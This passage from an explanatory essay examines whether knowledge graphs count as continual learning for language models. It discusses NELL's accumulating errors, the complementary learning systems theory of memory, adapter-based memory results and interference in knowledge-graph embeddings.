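The 1% figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. In this artificial world, someone's occupation depends only on their university, so a rational reader who learns that the university was different should change their mind about the occupation. In the real world, a reader who had seen many articles calling someone an engineer would still believe them after learning that the person had studied elsewhere. The experiment also used only one small model and one editing method, a low-rank adapter, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

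The best reply to the argument is that it applies more strongly to invented edits than to news. There is no fact about what would be true if Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, but Lind either still works at Norvane or doesn't, and someone can find out which, even if the answer is unknown for a while. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing editors on events from after a model's training cutoff. Many consequences of such events are certain, including the answer to "Which firm does Tomas Reyes run?", and editors often fail on those too.

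For the uncertain consequences, a system can lower its confidence and check, as PACMI's "needs verification" label is meant to ensure. This leaves open how confident it should be in the meantime. Until someone finds out what Lind did next, a test can fairly penalise a model for stating her employer as a certainty, but it can't establish whether the model should put the chance that she is still at Norvane at 40% or 70%.

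## Whether a knowledge graph counts as continual learning

Once a graph holds the record of Reyes's appointment, a model that reads it can name him correctly although none of its weights have changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues call this "non-parametric continual learning", where "non-parametric" means that it leaves the weights alone. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes retrieval as the most widely deployed form of continual learning, but also as "a slightly different beast", because the knowledge stays outside the model. The argument for counting it as the real thing has four steps:

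1. Continual learning requires gaining new knowledge without losing old knowledge.
2. A knowledge graph does this for facts.
3. A language model that reads the graph gains whatever the graph gains.
4. So a graph with a reader is a working model of continual learning.

### Whether keeping facts is enough

The first premise gives a requirement for continual learning, and a system can meet that requirement without being a continual learner. The conclusion follows only if gaining new knowledge without losing old knowledge is sufficient. The definition in *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* also requires the learner to use its knowledge and apply what it learned in one situation to others.

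Gutiérrez and colleagues introduce the subject with the example of lawyers who keep up with changing law. A knowledge graph can record that a statute changed on 1 March, but adding that record doesn't supply the skill of drafting a contract that satisfies the new statute, which a lawyer has learned after working under it for a year.

The best reply is to claim only that updating a knowledge graph counts as continual learning of facts. To keep up with Norvane's management, a system needs the right names and dates and a way to produce them when someone asks. The model can already read and answer questions. *Continual Learning Exam* also counts a change outside the weights as learning if later performance improves.

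This reply works, but it supports a much narrower conclusion. Some commentators, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think current models fall short of human-level AI because they lack continual learning. They mean that models can't learn from experience on the job as people do, and giving a model an accurate list of chief executives wouldn't meet that objection. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, expect that better handling of context, richer memory and more frequent training will give much the same result without a new learning method. A graph could be one part of such a system.

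Under the usual definition, the learner also can't freely go back to its old data because of limits on memory, privacy or computing. This is much of what makes the problem hard, since a network that could retrain on everything together would forget little. A graph avoids the difficulty by keeping all its old records. That works well for public facts about companies. It is less useful to a hospital that has to delete its patients' records after ten years, because once they were deleted, the graph would keep nothing of what those patients' cases had in common.

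### A graph that grew by reading the web

The second premise is nearly true by definition if it covers only existing records, because adding a triple leaves the others unchanged. But a system that builds its own graph must select which facts to add, and the facts already in the graph can influence that selection.

The best-known example is the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, which began reading the web in January 2010. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It then repeated a loop:

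1. Four programs proposed new facts. One searched ordinary sentences for phrases such as "mayor of X", and another searched lists and tables on web pages. A third judged names by their form, such as their last word. The fourth used rules to infer new facts from old ones.
2. NELL accepted a proposal as a belief if one program gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several programs proposed it, provided that it didn't clash with an existing category.
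3. The programs learned new phrases, page layouts and rules from the enlarged set of beliefs.

For the first two programs, the probability was $1 - 0.5^c$, where $c$ is the number of accepted patterns that found the fact. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.94, so a fact needed four patterns to be added on one program's evidence alone.

NELL went through the loop 66 times and accepted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of which assigned something to a category. Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column applies the resulting estimates to all the beliefs from that third.

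| Rounds | New beliefs | Estimated accuracy | Wrong beliefs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 9,000 |
| 23 to 44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 23,000 |
| 45 to 66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 33,000 |

Carlson and colleagues traced one of NELL's errors to web pages about browser settings. NELL already listed cookies as baked goods, so it learned from these pages that the phrase "X are enabled in" goes with baked goods. It then used the phrase to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The program that classified names by their form gave the same result because the name ends in "cookies". NELL accepted this as a belief, and the 2010 version never withdrew beliefs it had accepted.

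NELL technically satisfied the second premise, because no old belief changed as it accumulated mistakes. The errors spread through the phrases and rules, which many facts shared. A store with a fixed extraction program makes mistakes too, but a wrong triple doesn't cause the program to make more. Such a program doesn't get better at reading either, and reading better each day was the part of NELL's task that looked most like learning.

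NELL's later rounds would probably have been less accurate even without feedback from earlier errors, because it found the easy facts first. Accuracy also varied widely by topic. All the sampled beliefs about sports coaches were correct, compared with 20% to 44% of those about types of product. Later versions could remove beliefs, and people flagged tens of thousands of errors. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million beliefs, 3.8 million of them with high confidence, and the accuracy of its most confident readings had risen over the years. Designers can therefore correct this kind of drift, although NELL needed outside help to do it.

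The 2010 figures don't measure whether NELL was up to date, because NELL had no way to represent time. The judges marked a belief as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. By that standard, (Norvane, chief executive, Ada Lind) would still count as correct in April 2026.

### What the reader gains

The third premise is the weakest as it stands. The model receives only the few records that the software puts in its prompt, and its ability to interpret them was fixed in training. When Poikarayil and colleagues put both an old and a new value in the prompt, the larger of their two models answered about twice as many questions correctly as the smaller one, even though the store had gained the same facts in both cases.

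The gap can be wider when the new material is more complex than a simple fact. Suppose Norvane invents a programming language and records all its rules in a graph. A model that hasn't been trained on the language would have to find and combine dozens of rules to write a short program. The model's developers could put the manual and some examples in the prompt, and current models learn a lot from such material. But the model has to process it again for every task, and it doesn't become more fluent as it writes more programs.

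Retrieval can also miss patterns that appear only across many records. For example, a thousand appointment records might show that Norwegian firms usually promote from within, but retrieval wouldn't put all thousand in the prompt for a question about Norvane's next chief executive. A program could easily count the internal promotions, but only if someone thought to ask for the count.

A good argument on the other side is that a model can do more with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact in its weights. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from experiments with rats that began in 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When put back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water, so they had learned where it was before that knowledge was useful to them.

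Language models seem to do this poorly when they learn through their weights, and the reversal curse is one example. A model can answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave models a retrieval system that always supplied the relevant piece of past experience, and the models improved on many tests of this kind. When a fact is stored as a record, the model can work out how to use it once a question is asked, so training doesn't have to cover that use in advance.

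Real systems don't have perfect retrieval. The models also had to learn to use what they retrieved, from training examples that paired useful information with a task that needed it. A model therefore benefits from information added to the graph only if the software finds the right record and training has taught the model to use it. Both conditions often hold for a question like "Who runs Norvane?" but much less often for a new programming language.

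### A fast store and a slow one

The strongest case for the graph comes from a theory of human and animal memory. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) tried to explain why the brain stores new memories in one place and old ones in another. After an operation removed large parts of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue, a patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of facts and events. He had also lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his more distant memories seemed intact.

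Their explanation is that the brain has two learning systems because one can't do both jobs:

- The hippocampus records an experience quickly. It uses patterns in which few neurons are active, so that even similar experiences overlap little.
- The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly through connections that many memories share. This lets it pick up what different experiences have in common.

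The hippocampus later reactivates its memories, including during sleep, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues therefore describe the hippocampus as the teacher of the neocortex as well as a memory store. Like replay in a neural network, reactivation mixes new memories with old ones, so the neocortex can absorb the new ones without catastrophic interference.

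Transfer has to be slow for a statistical reason too. Each experience is one sample of how the world works. A network that adjusts fully to every sample ends up reflecting only the latest one, while small adjustments average over many. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who hears Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon on television during their grandfather's seventieth birthday party. If they later recall the words in many other settings, the neocortex retains the words without the memory of the party.

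Animal experiments support the idea that memories move. Rats that had learned to fear a place or prefer a food performed at chance if researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day of learning, but did much better if the damage came later. Fading alone can't explain this, because older memories survived better than newer ones.

A knowledge graph does the job of the fast store because it can record a fact after one exposure without disturbing earlier records. HippoRAG 2 explicitly compares the graph to the hippocampus and the language model to the neocortex. The match isn't exact, because the hippocampus records the circumstances of an experience and a triple leaves most of them out. HippoRAG 2 comes closer than a bare graph because it also keeps the original passages.

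This design lacks the other half of the theory, the transfer to the neocortex, because the language model never learns from the graph. If Norvane's chatbot used the graph every day for five years and someone then disconnected it, the model would go back to answering "Lind", as it would have on the first day.

### Adding the missing half

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, make the same criticism of current memory systems, including those built on graphs, writing that they have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". Their own system, CLAM, uses a second network to turn a user's past conversations into a low-rank adapter for the language model. They train this network in advance, so making an adapter for a new user takes one pass and no further training. CLAM also searches the conversations by similarity and puts the closest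 passages in the prompt.

The first three columns of scores give the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. The last two give the number of correct answers, out of 29, to another benchmark's questions about facts that had changed.

| Model | Adapter alone | Retrieval alone | Both | Changed facts, retrieval alone | Changed facts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
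| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 | 18 | 16 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 18 | 20 |

The adapter works poorly as a replacement for retrieval but improves results when used alongside it. It helped most, by 12 to 15 points, on the 36% of LoCoMo questions for which the search missed the evidence. It also added about 5 points for two of the three models when the prompt always contained the right evidence.

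Suri and Manocha conclude that the weights hold something that retrieval can't supply, such as preferences that emerge over many conversations. That may be right, but each adapter also includes a fixed part shared by all users, so some of the 5 points could come from general practice at answering questions like these. Testing the model with another user's adapter would show how much.

On changing facts, the adapter lowered the score for two models and raised it for one. The differences are only two or three answers, so they don't establish that the adapter does harm, but they are a reason to test any such system separately on changed facts. A better overall score can hide a tendency to give old values.

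A knowledge graph could be a good source of training data for transferring facts into the model more slowly. Developers could turn its records into varied training texts and mix the new facts with old ones, as the theory recommends. The records' dates would show which ones to leave out or mark as history. This would be one way to carry out Dorovatas and colleagues' proposal to store new material at once and train the model on some of it later.

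It is less clear which facts should move from the store into the model's weights. Armstrong's words will never change, but a firm could replace its chief executive again before slow training on the current one has finished. It may be right to leave facts like that in the store. The missing transfer into the weights matters more for skills and general patterns.

### What happens when a network learns the graph

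So far it is unclear whether a graph's separate records or the links between them protect it from forgetting. Knowledge-graph embedding helps distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the triples but stores them in shared numbers rather than in separate records. It represents every entity and relation numerically, usually to predict missing links. Continual knowledge-graph embedding tries to keep these numbers current as the graph changes.

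One common design gives each entity $x$ a list of numbers $v_x$ and each relation $r$ a matrix $M_r$, and scores a triple by

$$S(x, r, y) = v_x \cdot (M_r v_y)$$

A high score means the triple is probably true. If training adjusts only $v_x$, the scoring model is the one-layer network from the two-key example, with $v_x$ as the weights and $M_r v_y$ as the key.

Suppose Ada Lind founded Norvane and ran it until someone replaced her. The key for "founder, Ada Lind" is (1, 0), the key for "chief executive, Ada Lind" is (0.8, 0.6), and Norvane's numbers are (1, 0.33), so both triples score 1. After Lind is replaced, training lowers the chief executive triple's score to 0 by subtracting (0.8, 0.6) from Norvane's numbers, which leaves (0.2, −0.27). This also lowers the founder triple's score from 1 to 0.2. Deleting the chief executive triple from an ordinary graph would not have changed the founder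 triple.

McClelland and colleagues ran an early experiment of this sort, based on a network by David Rumelhart. They took the facts from a small graph of living things, with triples such as (robin, can, fly). Given an entity and a relation, the network had to produce the right completions. Every entity passed through the same eight units. After 500 passes through the facts in mixed order, the network represented similar things similarly, with the two birds close together and far from the trees.

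They then added a sparrow and taught the network only what kind of thing it is, mixing this with the old facts. The network could then also answer questions about what a sparrow has and can do, by treating it like the birds it already knew.

Next they taught it that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. This slightly improved its answers about fish and badly damaged those about other birds. When they mixed the penguin facts with the rest of the training facts, the network learned them more slowly and its other answers hardly changed.

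This was a tiny network, and modern embedding methods include protections it lacked. For example, a developer can freeze the old numbers and train only those of newly added entities. That stops the old scores from changing, but does so by keeping the new numbers separate. It also doesn't help with Reyes's appointment if Norvane and Reyes are both already in the graph.

Old facts are protected when each has its own record, which no other update changes. Links can lose this guarantee even without a neural network. In *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026), each link has a fast strength, which jumps when two things appear together and soon fades, and a slow strength, which builds up with repetition. Repeated associations can become stable inside the store, but the result depends on the order in which documents arrive, whereas a set of triples comes out the same in any order.

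### What the links add

A plain list of dated facts has that protection too. If each line of a spreadsheet contains a subject, a relation, an object and the dates, adding Reyes leaves the line about Norvane's founder unchanged. Software can also add an end date to Lind's line, find who was chief executive in January, or look up which firm Reyes runs. Such a list holds the same information as a graph, and following a link means using the object of one line to look up another.

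Unlike a list of ordinary sentences, a graph gives Norvane the same node wherever it appears, so a search can go from the firm to Reyes and then to his university. This is probably why HippoRAG 2 gained more over similarity search on questions that combine several passages than on simple factual ones. Links can also record which notes depend on others, as PACMI's do, so that a change in one note prompts a check of those that depend on it.

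Links also make a simple kind of generalisation possible. If a graph records that birds have feathers, someone who adds an egret only has to link it to "bird", and a rule can then infer that egrets have feathers. Some rules need exceptions, as the rule that birds fly does for penguins. McClelland and colleagues point out that such exceptions become hard to manage in a large graph, especially when an entity belongs to several categories whose rules conflict. The neural network learned which animals were alike without being told, but only because the animals shared weights.

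Adding links between notes doesn't necessarily improve answers. In Suri and Manocha's tests on LoCoMo, A-Mem, a system that writes linked notes about conversations, scored 28.7% to 40.9%, depending on the model. Similarity search over the original conversations scored 40.6% to 47.7%. The small models in these tests also wrote A-Mem's notes, so its lower scores may be due more to poor notes than to the links. A fairer test would give two systems the same dated facts and let only one follow the links between them. Both should do equally well on a question like "Who runs Norvane?", because one current record contains the whole answer.
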